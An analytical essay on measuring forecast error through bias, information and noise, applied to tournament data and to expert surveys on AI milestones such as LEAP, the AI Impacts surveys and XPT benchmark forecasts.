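Satopää and colleagues measure bias, information and noise (BIN) on the probit scale, which has no upper or lower limit. They assume each event has a hidden quantity, Z*, which is the sum of all past and future signals for or against it. The event happens if Z* is above zero. Across many events, Z* follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and its mean sets the base rate. A mean of −0.84, for example, means that 20% of events happen.

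The forecaster notices some of the relevant signals, picks up irrelevant ones as well, and may judge all of them too favourably or too unfavourably. The sum of these impressions is the forecaster's reading, Z, which also follows a bell curve. Three parameters relate it to Z*:

bias: μ = mean of Z − mean of Z*

information: γ = covariance of Z and Z*

noise: δ = variance of Z − γ

Information runs from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for complete knowledge of everything that will decide the event. Noise has no upper limit, and bias can have either sign. The forecaster then turns the reading into a probability:

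forecast = Φ(Z / √(1 − γ))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and 1 − γ is the variance of everything the forecaster hasn't seen. The less the forecaster knows, the closer the forecast from a given reading is to 50%.

Neither μ nor δ appears in this last formula, because the model assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. Without this assumption nobody could estimate the parameters, because a forecaster who knew both would correct for them, and the corrected forecasts would look exactly like those of an unbiased, noise-free person with less information, namely γ²/(γ + δ). The assumption is reasonable when a proper score gives people a motive to remove the errors they know about, but less reasonable for someone who exaggerates on purpose.

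The model has one set of parameters for a whole group. A member's lasting optimism therefore counts as noise, together with the pattern and occasion noise described earlier. Satopää and colleagues fit two groups at once to the same questions, which gives the probability that one of them has, say, less noise than the other. They also tried the method where they controlled the answer. People predicted the moves of computer programs in a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal, after the researchers had altered the record of earlier moves either at random or always in the same direction. The model picked up which kind of distortion each group had faced. (A free package for the statistical language R, BINtools, does the calculations.)

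When one group forecasts better than another, the share of the improvement credited to bias, noise or information depends on the order in which they are changed. The paper gives an extreme example. One group knows nothing and answers 0 or 1 at random, for a Brier score of 0.5, while the other is always right and scores 0. If the first group gets full information but keeps its overwhelming noise, its score stays at 0.5, and removing the noise afterwards accounts for the whole improvement. If the noise is removed first, the group answers 0.5 every time and scores 0.25, so noise and information account for 0.25 each. Satopää and colleagues average over all possible orders, a solution from game theory called the Shapley value, which here credits 0.375 to noise and 0.125 to information.

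### Training, teams and selection

They applied the model to the Good Judgment Project, whose thousands of participants forecast world events in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. One question was whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. Each comparison covers 87 to 191 yes-or-no questions that were open for at most 180 days, and uses the forecasts that stood 30 days before the answer was known. The researchers recoded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo. Such changes happened about 19% of the time. A positive bias means a group expected too many of them.

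The widest contrast is between untrained individuals and superforecasters, on 140 questions. The brackets hold 95% intervals.

| | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.36 (0.14 to 0.60) | −0.09 (−0.30 to 0.12) |
| Information | 0.32 (0.22 to 0.41) | 0.60 (0.52 to 0.67) |
| Noise | 1.02 (0.78 to 1.32) | 0.28 (0.15 to 0.48) |
| Observed Brier score | 0.19 | 0.08 |

Information accounts for 24% of the variance in the untrained group's readings (0.32 out of 1.34) and 68% of the variance in the superforecasters' (0.60 out of 0.88). The estimates imply that untrained individuals gave an average forecast of 37% to events that happened 20% of the time, while superforecasters averaged 21%. Part of the untrained group's excess comes from noise, since forecasts near 0 have more room to move up than down. Without bias, the same noise would have raised their average forecast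 to 28%. Always forecasting the 20% base rate would have scored 0.16, which is better than the untrained individuals did with a month to go.

The project also randomly assigned people to a tutorial in probabilistic reasoning, to teams that debated forecasts online, or to both. Superforecasters were the top 2% of forecasters each year, who worked together the next year. The last three columns below show how much each parameter contributed to the improvement, as a share of the Brier score the model predicts for the comparison group.

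| Change | Observed Brier score | From less bias | From more information | From less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training individuals | 0.21 to 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training teams | 0.18 to 0.16 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Teaming untrained people | 0.22 to 0.18 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Teaming trained people | 0.19 to 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Trained teams to superforecasters | 0.14 to 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |
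| Untrained individuals to superforecasters | 0.19 to 0.08 | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

Noise reduction ranks first in every row, including the two for training, even though the project designed the training to correct biases such as base-rate neglect. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the training helped people turn vague hunches into consistent numbers. They find clear evidence of reduced bias for only one of the three methods, teaming, and note that the project had warned its teams about groupthink. The superforecaster rows need more caution because the project did not assign those people at random but selected them for their low scores, which very noisy forecasters rarely achieve.

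The paper also estimates that removing all noise would cut the comparison groups' Brier scores by about half (49 to 56%), while removing all bias would cut them by 17 to 35% and full information by 15 to 27%. These are again Shapley values, which average over the different orders in which the improvements could be made. In some of those orders, a group gains full information before its noise is removed, which raises the estimate for noise because noise does the most damage to people who know a lot. Under the paper's formula for the expected Brier score, removing only the noise from the untrained individuals' forecasts would lower their score from 0.25 to 0.15, or about 40%.

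The starting point of 0.25 is too high, because the group scored 0.19. The same formula gives 0.13 for superforecasters, who scored 0.08. The model reproduces the gap between the groups well but overestimates both scores by about 0.05, so its ranking of the three contributions is more trustworthy than a claim like "half of the error is noise". Satopää and colleagues concede that the noise term could absorb systematic effects the model leaves out, though they consider this implausible after testing it on simulated data.

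About ten days before an answer was due, superforecasters became more biased than ordinary trained teams because they pushed their probabilities for unlikely events too close to zero. Cutting a forecast from 5% to 0.5% improves the score slightly when the event doesn't happen, and someone who wants to finish first may accept a heavy loss on the rare occasions when it does. Satopää and colleagues can't prove that this was the motive. If it was, the assumption that forecasters have already removed every error they know about is false for the best performers near the deadline.

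### Why averaging works

In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (2023), a follow-up using the same tournament, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues treated the crowd forecast as a forecaster with its own bias, information and noise. A month before resolution, averaging the probabilities of untrained individuals improved the expected Brier score by 0.07 through lower noise. But the average also had more bias and less information than the typical crowd member, which worsened the score by 0.02, for a net improvement of 0.05.

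The coin game shows how averaging loses information. Suppose one person sees the first toss and another sees the second. If both see heads, each answers 0.5 and so does their average, although together they know that the event has happened. If one sees heads and the other tails, the average is 0.25 for an event that is already impossible. Their forecasts differ only because they have seen different tosses, but averaging treats the difference as noise. Averaging still lowers the expected Brier score from 0.125 to 0.094, but the two would score 0 if they shared what they had seen.

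The added bias is the drift of averages toward 50% near the ends of the percentage scale. Forecasts of 1%, 10% and 40% average 17%, but only 10% when averaged on the probit scale. In the tournament data, probit averaging kept nearly all of the noise reduction and left bias and information almost unchanged. Trimming the extreme forecasts before averaging also removed most of the drift, but an organiser has no principled way to choose how much to trim. Enlarging the crowd from 5 to 75 untrained people brought only a small further gain and did not reduce the drift.

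Methods that try to recover information scattered among forecasters did better with untrained people. Prediction markets, in which participants bet against one another, improved all three components (bias, noise and information) and extracted the most information. A statistical method that pushes the average away from 50% also improved all three. Such corrections can overfit, meaning they treat noise as information, and one of them added noise at the longer horizons. With superforecasters, plain averaging did about as well as anything else except shortly before the questions resolved. Their remaining disagreement was probably mostly noise.

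For long-range forecasts, the follow-up recommends giving everyone relevant base rates to reduce bias and then averaging the probits to reduce noise. It argues that people are about equally ignorant of the distant future, so averaging loses little private information. The follow-up didn't test this advice. Its data stop at 60 days, and the tournament didn't compare people who saw a base rate with people who didn't.

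The best choice of forecaster also depends on whether an organiser plans to average forecasts. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of one language model on past news questions, each rewarded with a different proper score. They tested the versions on 965 new questions with horizons of 7 to 90 days, of which 28.5% resolved "yes". The version trained on the Brier score achieved a Brier score of 0.1648, and the version trained on the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, achieved a Brier score of 0.1653. BIN estimates showed more information in the Brier version and less noise in the log version. Turtel and colleagues suggest that an unbiased but noisy forecaster suits users who can average many answers, while a steadier one suits users who act on a single answer. They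 trained most versions only once, but the contrast between these two persisted when they repeated the training with three random seeds.

### From one-month questions to AI milestones

The model assumes that events are independent given the base rate and the group's parameters, so a single surprise that affects many events can look like bias here too. For example, a perfectly calibrated group might give a 20% chance to each of twenty milestones that will all happen if one training method works and won't happen otherwise. There is a one in five chance that all twenty happen, and the fitted model would then show a severe bias toward low probabilities.

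Satopää and colleagues checked for dependence between events by correlating people's forecasts for one event with the same people's forecasts for another, using more than 1,200 pairs of events per condition. The average correlation was 0.12, and in simulations their method still worked at such levels. But this check only shows whether people who gave high probabilities to one event also gave them to another, not whether the outcomes had a common cause. That limitation hardly matters for a mixture of bond yields, Arctic sea ice and the Syrian civil war, but they warn that economic indicators may depend on one another much more strongly. AI benchmarks resemble economic indicators. The problem is worse if an organiser turns one numerical forecast into several yes-or-no questions, such as whether a score will pass 70, 80 and 90%, because the answers then necessarily depend on each other.

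The model also counts overconfidence as noise, and bias covers only a consistent lean toward "yes" or "no". If all members of a group read the same trend lines and overreact to them, upward on some questions and downward on others, their errors cancel over many questions, so the model counts them as noise rather than bias. But on each question the whole group shares the error, so averaging removes none of it. The model estimates how closely members' readings move together on a question, but a high value can come from shared knowledge or from a shared misreading. A large noise estimate therefore doesn't mean that a bigger panel will help.

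A question about 2040 also has a horizon more than twenty-five times as long as the longest in the tournament analysis. Even within 60 days, lower bias contributed more to the benefit of teaming at the longer horizons, and extra information contributed more at the shorter ones. If that pattern continues, bias would make up a larger share of the error in long-range AI forecasts than the tournament figures suggest, though nobody can confirm it from two months of data. The size and sign of the bias don't carry over. The participants overestimated change in a set of questions where change was rare. In a field where AI systems often master tests within a year or two, the same habit of mind could produce forecasts that are too low.

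An organiser can apply the method to suitable questions. In simulations that resembled the tournament, the intervals around the estimates narrowed steadily as the number of questions rose from 10 to 200, and with 100 questions the typical estimation error stayed below 0.14 for every parameter. A panel would need about 100 resolved questions with short deadlines and outcomes that have varied causes. A mix of questions about court rulings, chip exports, company revenues and test results would be better than a hundred about benchmarks. The estimates would describe the group's forecasts for the coming months, but would be little guide to its forecasts for 2040.

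### How many questions a ranking needs

Picking out the best individuals takes even more data than comparing groups. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated tournaments of 100 independent questions with known true probabilities from 5% to 95%. Each simulated contestant missed the true probability by a fixed amount, randomly upward or downward. A contestant who was typically 10 points off won 78% of the time against one who was 15 points off, and 92% of the time against one who was 20 points off.

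Those odds worsen in a larger field. When Aldous entered 300 contestants whose typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 points, the most accurate never won, and the winner was most often around the 100th most accurate. The most accurate contestants all gave nearly the true probabilities, so they received nearly the same score. The less accurate contestants' scores varied widely, and a few of them had erred, by luck, toward what actually happened. For example, if every true probability is 50%, a perfect forecaster has a total squared error of exactly 25 over 100 questions. Someone who answers 30% or 70% at random has an expected total of 29, with a standard deviation of 1.83, so the luckiest of a few hundred such people can beat the perfect forecaster with a total near 23.

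The result depends on some forecasters being almost perfect. When Aldous raised everyone's error, so that the best contestant was 10 or 15 points off, the better forecasters won more often, though still less often than most people would guess. He says the least realistic part of his model is the assumption that contestants err independently. People who read the same evidence tend to err in the same direction, so a real crowd would produce fewer of the lucky combinations of errors.

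MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, turns the problem into a rule of thumb. If two people's forecasts typically differ by *D*, luck gives the difference between their mean Brier scores a standard deviation of at most *D*/√*N* over *N* independent questions. For the better forecaster to come out ahead about 98% of the time, the expected gap *G* between the two scores has to be twice that, which requires

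N = (2D / G)²

A forecaster who is always 10 points off has an expected Brier score 0.01 worse than someone who knows the true probabilities. With *D* = 0.1 and *G* = 0.01, the formula gives 400 questions for a dependable ranking. After 100 questions, the worse forecaster still has the better score 16% of the time. In practice, both forecasters are imperfect, which raises the number of questions needed. If one is 5 points off and the other 10, and their errors are independent, *D* is about 0.11 and *G* is 0.0075, so the formula gives close to 900 questions.

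MacKay tested his own record this way. He won his department's tournament on the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup by 0.002. A convincing margin would have been around 0.02, so he concluded that he had probably been lucky. The superforecasters have a stronger claim to skill. Aldous quotes the project's finding that they stayed accurate over hundreds of further questions, two years in a row, whereas people selected only for luck would have fallen back toward the average. He still thinks picking top performers from a single tournament deserves scrutiny.

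Even a few hundred questions may not be enough to separate information from noise in AI forecasts. Suppose one panelist is 10 points more optimistic than another on every benchmark question. If a single development moves all the benchmarks, the optimist will score better on nearly every question in a year of fast progress and worse on nearly every question in a slow one, and adding more benchmarks for the same year won't help. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 38 resolved questions. If two people's forecasts on them typically differed by 10 points, their mean Brier scores would have to be at least 0.032 apart before luck became an unlikely explanation, even if all 38 outcomes were independent.

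## What survey answers show before the outcome is known

Nobody can calculate the squared error of a forecast about 2040 until 2040. Before then, a survey organiser can measure how much the forecasters disagree, how wide a range each one gives, and how much the answers change with the wording of the question. The first two only describe the forecasters, but a large enough change between wordings can prove that some of the answers are wrong.

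### Stated uncertainty and disagreement in LEAP

The experts in LEAP's first three surveys, which FRI published in November 2025, disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave AI more than an 81% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it less than 30%. The top quarter expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in most of the sales revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while the bottom quarter expected them to bring in less than 10%. Many experts were also unsure of their own answers. The median expert thought generative AI would assist 18% of American work hours in 2030, but gave a one-in-four chance that the share would be below 9%.

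Most of this disagreement is between people in the same profession. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and superforecasters expected only slightly less progress than the experts did.

To compare disagreement with stated uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues built what they call pooled distributions. An expert's 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles describe part of a probability distribution, and an assumption about its shape supplies the rest. Mixing the experts' distributions in equal shares gives the outcomes that the average expert predicts, with their probabilities. The variance of any such mixture has two parts:

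variance of the pool = average variance of the individual distributions + variance of the individual means

Suppose one expert expects a benchmark score of 60% and another expects 80%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average variance from their stated uncertainty is 100, and the variance from their disagreement, measured between the two means, is also 100, so each makes up half of the total of 200. In LEAP, across all questions that let forecasters express uncertainty, stated uncertainty accounted for 49% of the total variation and disagreement for 51%.

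These figures don't split the experts' error into bias and noise, because the two parts they measure are the same whatever the outcome. In the example, if the score turns out to be 70%, the mean of the two forecasts is exactly right. If it turns out to be 95%, the forecasts have a shared error of −25 points, or 625 when squared. The split is half and half in both cases. A panel that agrees on a wrong answer and states narrow ranges would have little of either part.

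Not all of the 51% is noise. Some of it may be information, for instance if staff at AI companies have seen results that other panelists haven't, and some may come from different readings of a question. Two people with identical expectations about AI can give 80% and 30% for the Millennium Prize question if they disagree about what counts as substantial help.

Comparing the experts' disagreement with their stated uncertainty can suggest whether they are overconfident. Over many questions, a well-calibrated person's mean squared error should equal the average variance they state. The experts' average squared error includes the variance between their forecasts, so it can't be smaller than their disagreement. If disagreement exceeds the average stated variance, their ranges are therefore too narrow on average, even if the group's mean matches every outcome exactly. The LEAP experts' split is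 51 to 49, with disagreement slightly larger, and any error they share would widen the gap between their actual error and their stated variance. But the margin is small and depends on how one converts percentiles into variances and averages over questions with different units. Experts who read a question differently also aren't forecasting the same outcome. The split gives a reason to suspect overconfidence, but it doesn't show how far the crowd forecast is from the truth or in which direction.

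### How far apart AI researchers are

AI Impacts asks about human-level AI in two versions. Some participants forecast "high-level machine intelligence", defined as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts asks each version in both of the survey's forms, requesting either the years for a 10, 50 and 90% chance or the probabilities for three fixed horizons.

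*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) re-examines the raw answers from the 2023 round. The middle 70% of the answers lie between the values in the outer columns below.

| Milestone | What respondents estimated | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | Years until a 50% chance | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| All tasks | Chance within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
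| All tasks | Chance within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |
| All occupations | Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| All occupations | Chance within 20 years | 0% | 2% | 30% |
| All occupations | Chance within 50 years | 0% | 10% | 60% |

The survey's best-known result, a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, does not show this spread. The original analysis fitted a curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the probabilities for each year. A few enormous answers would have distorted an average of the years themselves. They raised the mean answer for a 50% chance of automating all occupations to about 784,000 years. Adamczewski recommends publishing the range of opinion beside the aggregate. When he combined the task and occupation answers into one curve, the median expert gave a 20% chance by 2048, but the middle half ranged from 1% to 60%.

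For the years 2080 and 2100, the occupation answers form one cluster near 0% and another near 100%. An average in between would describe a view few respondents hold. The clusters could come from two theories of how AI will develop or from two readings of the question, and the answers alone can't show which.

AI Impacts surveyed researchers for its latest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, so the answers were more than 18 months old by then. About 10% of the 19,874 invitations received a reply, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account. The aggregate forecast was a 50% chance that AI could do all tasks by 2042. Opinions on risk varied as widely as those on timing had in 2023. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles for the chance of human extinction or extreme disempowerment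 as 1%, 10% and 25%.

A survey can produce a wide spread of answers and still miss some views. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues it samples from. If these researchers expect faster progress than their academic colleagues do, under-representing them makes the aggregate forecast later, and no one could detect this from the other respondents' answers.

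### What a gap between two wordings proves

Among respondents asked to name years, the median 50% date for all tasks was 20 years away. Among those asked for probabilities, the median was only 30% at 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years. The two groups' medians should match, since a date and a probability can express the same belief. AI Impacts assigned the question forms at random, so apart from chance, the 20-year gap comes from the form of the question.

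Adamczewski finds the same pattern for other milestones. Among people who gave probabilities, the median answer was a 50% chance of automating a retail salesperson's job by 2043. Among people who named years, 2043 was at the 85th percentile, so about 85% of them expected it earlier.

Such a gap sets a minimum for the error. Call the two medians m₁ and m₂, the gap between them g, and the date on which the event happens T. The distance from m₁ to m₂ can't be longer than the route that goes by way of T:

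g ≤ |m₁ − T| + |m₂ − T|

If two median forecasts for the same milestone are g years apart, their errors add up to at least g, so at least one is off by g/2 years or more. The 2023 survey's medians are 2043 and 2063, so at least one is off by 10 years or more. Both are off by exactly 10 years if machines reach the milestone in 2053, and by 8 and 28 years if they reach it in 2035.

The median date of a good forecast can still miss the actual date, because the future contains surprises. So T can also stand for the 50% date that the best use of today's evidence would give. Respondents to both forms of the question were asked for that date, so at least one group's median is ten years or more away from it, and this error isn't due to later surprises.

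A survey ten times as large would estimate the two medians more precisely, but they would still be about 20 years apart. Sampling error matters only for deciding how much of an observed gap is real. If the gap has a standard error of 3 years, a cautious organiser would subtract two standard errors, or 6 years, from the 20 before halving, which leaves a minimum error of 7 years.

Averaging the two versions does help. The squared-error identity applies to two medians as it does to two people:

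average squared error of the medians = squared error of their midpoint + (g/2)²

If two wordings of a question produce forecasts 20 years apart, publishing the midpoint instead of one of the two picked at random lowers the expected squared error by 100 squared years. It doesn't reduce any error the two forecasts share. A small gap doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate, since both wordings can produce the same date and that date can be wrong by decades. A large gap also doesn't show which wording gives the better forecast.

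The bound also applies to probabilities. At the 20-year horizon, the medians for all tasks were 50% and 30%, so at least one is 10 points or more from the right probability. For very small probabilities, ratios are more useful than differences. In an FRI survey from 2023, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of a lightning strike. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) cites this 750,000-fold difference as a warning about question wording. Whatever caused the difference, at least one of the two answers must be wrong by a factor of at least √750,000, or about 870. One of LEAP's authors replied that the case shows the difficulty of eliciting very low probabilities more than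 the effect of phrasing, which may be right.

Two groups' answers to the same question can also be too far apart for both to be right. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would achieve 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The benchmark comes from METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public, so either the superforecasters' median or the public's will be wrong by at least four and a half years. The three groups agreed much more closely about the near term, with medians between 3 and 3.5 hours for the longest tasks AI would complete with 80% success at the end of 2026.

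### Are "all tasks" and "all occupations" the same question?

The largest gap in the AI Impacts surveys is between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for occupations, and it has appeared in every round. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that respondents in the 2016 round gave a 50% chance that all occupations would be automated within 122 years. Korzekwa and his co-authors give the occupation dates for 2022 and 2023 in the journal version of the 2023 paper, and Portfolio gives the latest of these dates along with the series for tasks.

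| Survey round | 50% date, all tasks | 50% date, all occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

If the two questions meant the same thing, the latest gap would mean at least one of the dates was wrong by 28 years or more. Read literally, the questions aren't quite the same, but the difference makes the answers harder to defend. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation. The reverse doesn't follow, because some tasks belong to no occupation. Full automation of occupations should therefore become feasible no later than full automation of tasks, but the respondents put it decades later.

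The bound survives without the assumption that the questions are identical. Let the milestones really arrive at T(tasks) and T(occupations), with T(occupations) no later than T(tasks), and let the forecasts put occupations g years after tasks. The number of years by which the task forecast is too early, plus the number by which the occupation forecast is too late, is then

g + T(tasks) − T(occupations)

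which is at least g. So either the task date is at least 28 years too early or the occupation date is at least 28 years too late.

This argument depends on respondents having read the definitions literally. In the discussion under Bouchard's post, the LEAP author called the view that tasks equal occupations "reasonably disputed". A researcher may picture a task as a short, separate assignment, and a job as many such assignments plus coordination, responsibility and unexpected problems. A machine could then do every task on a list and still fail at the job, so a later date for occupations would make sense. Some evidence suggests that respondents didn't keep the strict definition in mind. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi objects to a 10% chance that AI will be vastly better than humans two years after it can do every task better, because he thinks the definition already implies vast superiority.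 This is suggestive at most, since AI could be better at every task without being vastly better.

A difference in assumptions could also explain some of the gap, but hardly most of it. The forecast for tasks assumes that science continues undisrupted, so people who allowed for wars or bans when they answered about occupations would rightly give later dates. In the original analysis of the 2023 round, whose curves Adamczewski reproduces, the chance of automating all occupations reaches 20% in 2051, when the chance for all tasks is already above 50%. Disruption alone could account for this difference only if respondents saw at least a 60% chance that it would delay automation past 2051.

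According to Portfolio, AI Impacts finds the size of the gap unclear and thinks that differences in definition and wording may contribute. Either at least one of the forecasts is badly wrong, or many respondents answered a different question from the one on the page. Either way, a reader can't take 2042 as the researchers' date for human-level AI and ignore 2098. Adamczewski found that the earlier, task-based results have received far more coverage. He fits a single curve to both sets of answers, which gives a median of 2073 for the 2023 round, but this curve describes neither milestone if people had two different ones in mind. Asking the same people both questions side by side would be more informative, as would asking anyone who gives a later date for occupations which job would remain once machines could do every task.

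### The dispute over LEAP's three scenarios

Definitions also caused problems in a LEAP question that takes three and a half pages to describe slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can unload a dishwasher in some modern homes, though more slowly than most people. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and compresses years of research into days and weeks. Panelists forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for actual progress. FRI originally presented the average answers as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

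Bouchard's main complaint was that the list had no scenario with little or no progress. The "slow" scenario was itself demanding, so its label could anchor panelists to a high level of progress. The LEAP author, who was not speaking for the institute, replied that "best matching" covers any future slower than the slow scenario, that other LEAP questions cover a wider range, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. Bouchard answered that "best matching" doesn't prevent anchoring, and that nobody can tell from one version of a question how much the wording matters.

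Bouchard is right about the last point. To measure the effect, FRI would have to give a random half of the panel a version that includes a stagnation scenario and compare the answers. The LEAP author said the project was testing how sensitive its results are to framing and would publish more on this. The reply also shows that panelists disagreed about what AI could already do in 2025, and this disagreement may account for part of the spread in their answers about 2030.

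A separate criticism, which Bouchard raised and a pseudonymous writer developed, concerns what the 23% measures. As titotal (2025), in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, points out, a forecast of a vote share is not a probability. Adapting the figures from that post, suppose an expert sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. The expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. The expected vote share is

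0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20 = 36%

FRI scores the question by squared error, so 36% is this expert's best answer. (Under absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two vote shares.) By the same calculation, someone with the same view of the panel who answers 23% sees only about a 4% chance of rapid progress. But if they misread the question and entered their own probability, they see a 23% chance. One superforecaster said in the discussion that he had misread it this way, and titotal thinks many others probably did too.

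FRI asked for forecasts of the panel's votes because votes can be counted even if people still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. The institute can then score the forecasts and reward accuracy. Ezra Karger, LEAP's corresponding author, added that a forecast of peers' answers is useful even from someone who would call any future rapid. In titotal's view, a single number can't separate a belief about AI from a belief about the panel. The post recommends asking for the probability directly and adding a separate question that FRI can score.

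In December 2025, FRI corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that the problem doesn't greatly affect the report's five main findings, since each rests on several pieces of evidence, and titotal agreed that one question out of 18 doesn't invalidate the rest. The new wording describes the question accurately, but it doesn't show what the respondents had in mind, so the 23% remains hard to use as evidence of how likely the experts consider rapid progress.

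### When the same person answers twice

Measuring how consistent a person's forecasts are requires two answers from that person, not a comparison between groups, and there is little such evidence for AI milestones. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz, 2022) reports on a late-2019 survey that included people from the 2016 AI Impacts survey. The year by which they gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance, in aggregate, moved from 2062 to 2076. The change was not statistically significant, probably because so few people answered both times.

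Even a significant shift in the aggregate would reveal little about how consistent individuals were. If half the group moved their dates 30 years earlier and the other half 30 years later, the aggregate might hardly change although everyone had changed their mind. And as with LEAP's repeated question about 2040, news between the two surveys could explain any individual changes. The later AI Impacts rounds are even less useful for this purpose because the 2022 survey put the old questions to mostly new people, as a comment under *2022 ai expert survey results* notes.

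When a survey asks nearly the same question twice in one sitting, news can't explain a difference between the answers. AI Impacts asks everyone who completes its survey about extinction or a similar outcome in two different ways, drawn from four wordings. In 2023, the median answer was 5% for three of the wordings and 10% for the other. AI Impacts takes this as a sign that the finding is robust, which is fair for the group's median, but individuals could still contradict themselves. If one person answers 1% and then 20%, and another answers 20% and then 1%, the median is the same for both questions.

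AI Impacts has made anonymised responses public, so an analyst could look for such contradictions by pairing each person's two answers. The analyst could subtract the average difference between the wordings from each person's difference, then take half the mean square of what remains as a rough estimate of the occasion variance. That estimate would be too high if people read the two wordings differently.

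None of these results shows how far a person's date for an AI milestone moves when nothing relevant has changed. Until a panel repeats its timeline questions in different words, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement between AI experts is occasion noise.

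## Checking AI forecasts against outcomes

On the AI questions resolved so far, the error in large crowds' average forecasts has been almost entirely error that the forecasters share, largely because averaging a few hundred forecasts cancels most of their individual scatter. The shared portion of a single forecaster's error varies by question. When scores on one mathematics test jumped in 2022, shared error made up at least nine tenths of the typical forecaster's squared error, but on another mathematics test in 2025, nearly all of the squared error came from disagreement among forecasters. Crowds have underestimated benchmark scores more often than they have overestimated them, though not every year, and the direction of the error differs for revenue, computing power and public opinion.

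### The 2022 tournament three years later

By mid-2025, 38 questions from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had resolved. Three were about the best scores language models would achieve on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Another was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The institute published the probabilities that each group of forecasters had given to the actual outcomes.

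| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters underestimated it more. But across all resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. The educated members of the public whom FRI surveyed for comparison did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

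Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. If accuracy scores follow a bell curve, the median was about as accurate as a participant at the 84th percentile. Scatter among individual forecasts therefore reduced accuracy substantially, in line with the large role of noise in the Good Judgment Project. But this result doesn't show what share of squared error the median removed, because the gain is measured relative to the spread of accuracy between participants. If the typical squared error were 1,000, a gain of one standard deviation would remove 5% of the error if the standard deviation of participants' scores were 50, and 40% if it were 400.

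FRI also compared the participants with two simple formulas, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters didn't beat either. There is weak evidence that the crowd's median beat the no-change formula, but it didn't beat the trend formula. One reason is that many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A no-change forecast does well on those questions but badly on a test that AI systems master within three years, so the formulas' overall success doesn't justify forecasting that AI benchmark scores will stay the same.

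### How the split changed on one test

In mid-2021, the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the forecasters expected the best model to reach 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, and many considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely. Google's Minerva model then reached 50.3%. The shared error was −37.6 points, which is 1,414 when squared.

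The variance between the forecasters must have been much smaller. If all their central forecasts lay between 0 and 25%, the variance was at most 12.5² = 156, which would require half the forecasts to be at 0 and half at 25%. Shared error then accounts for at least 1,414 / (1,414 + 156), or 90%, of the members' average squared error. Removing all the noise would hardly have helped an individual, and a crowd of any size would still have missed by nearly 38 points.

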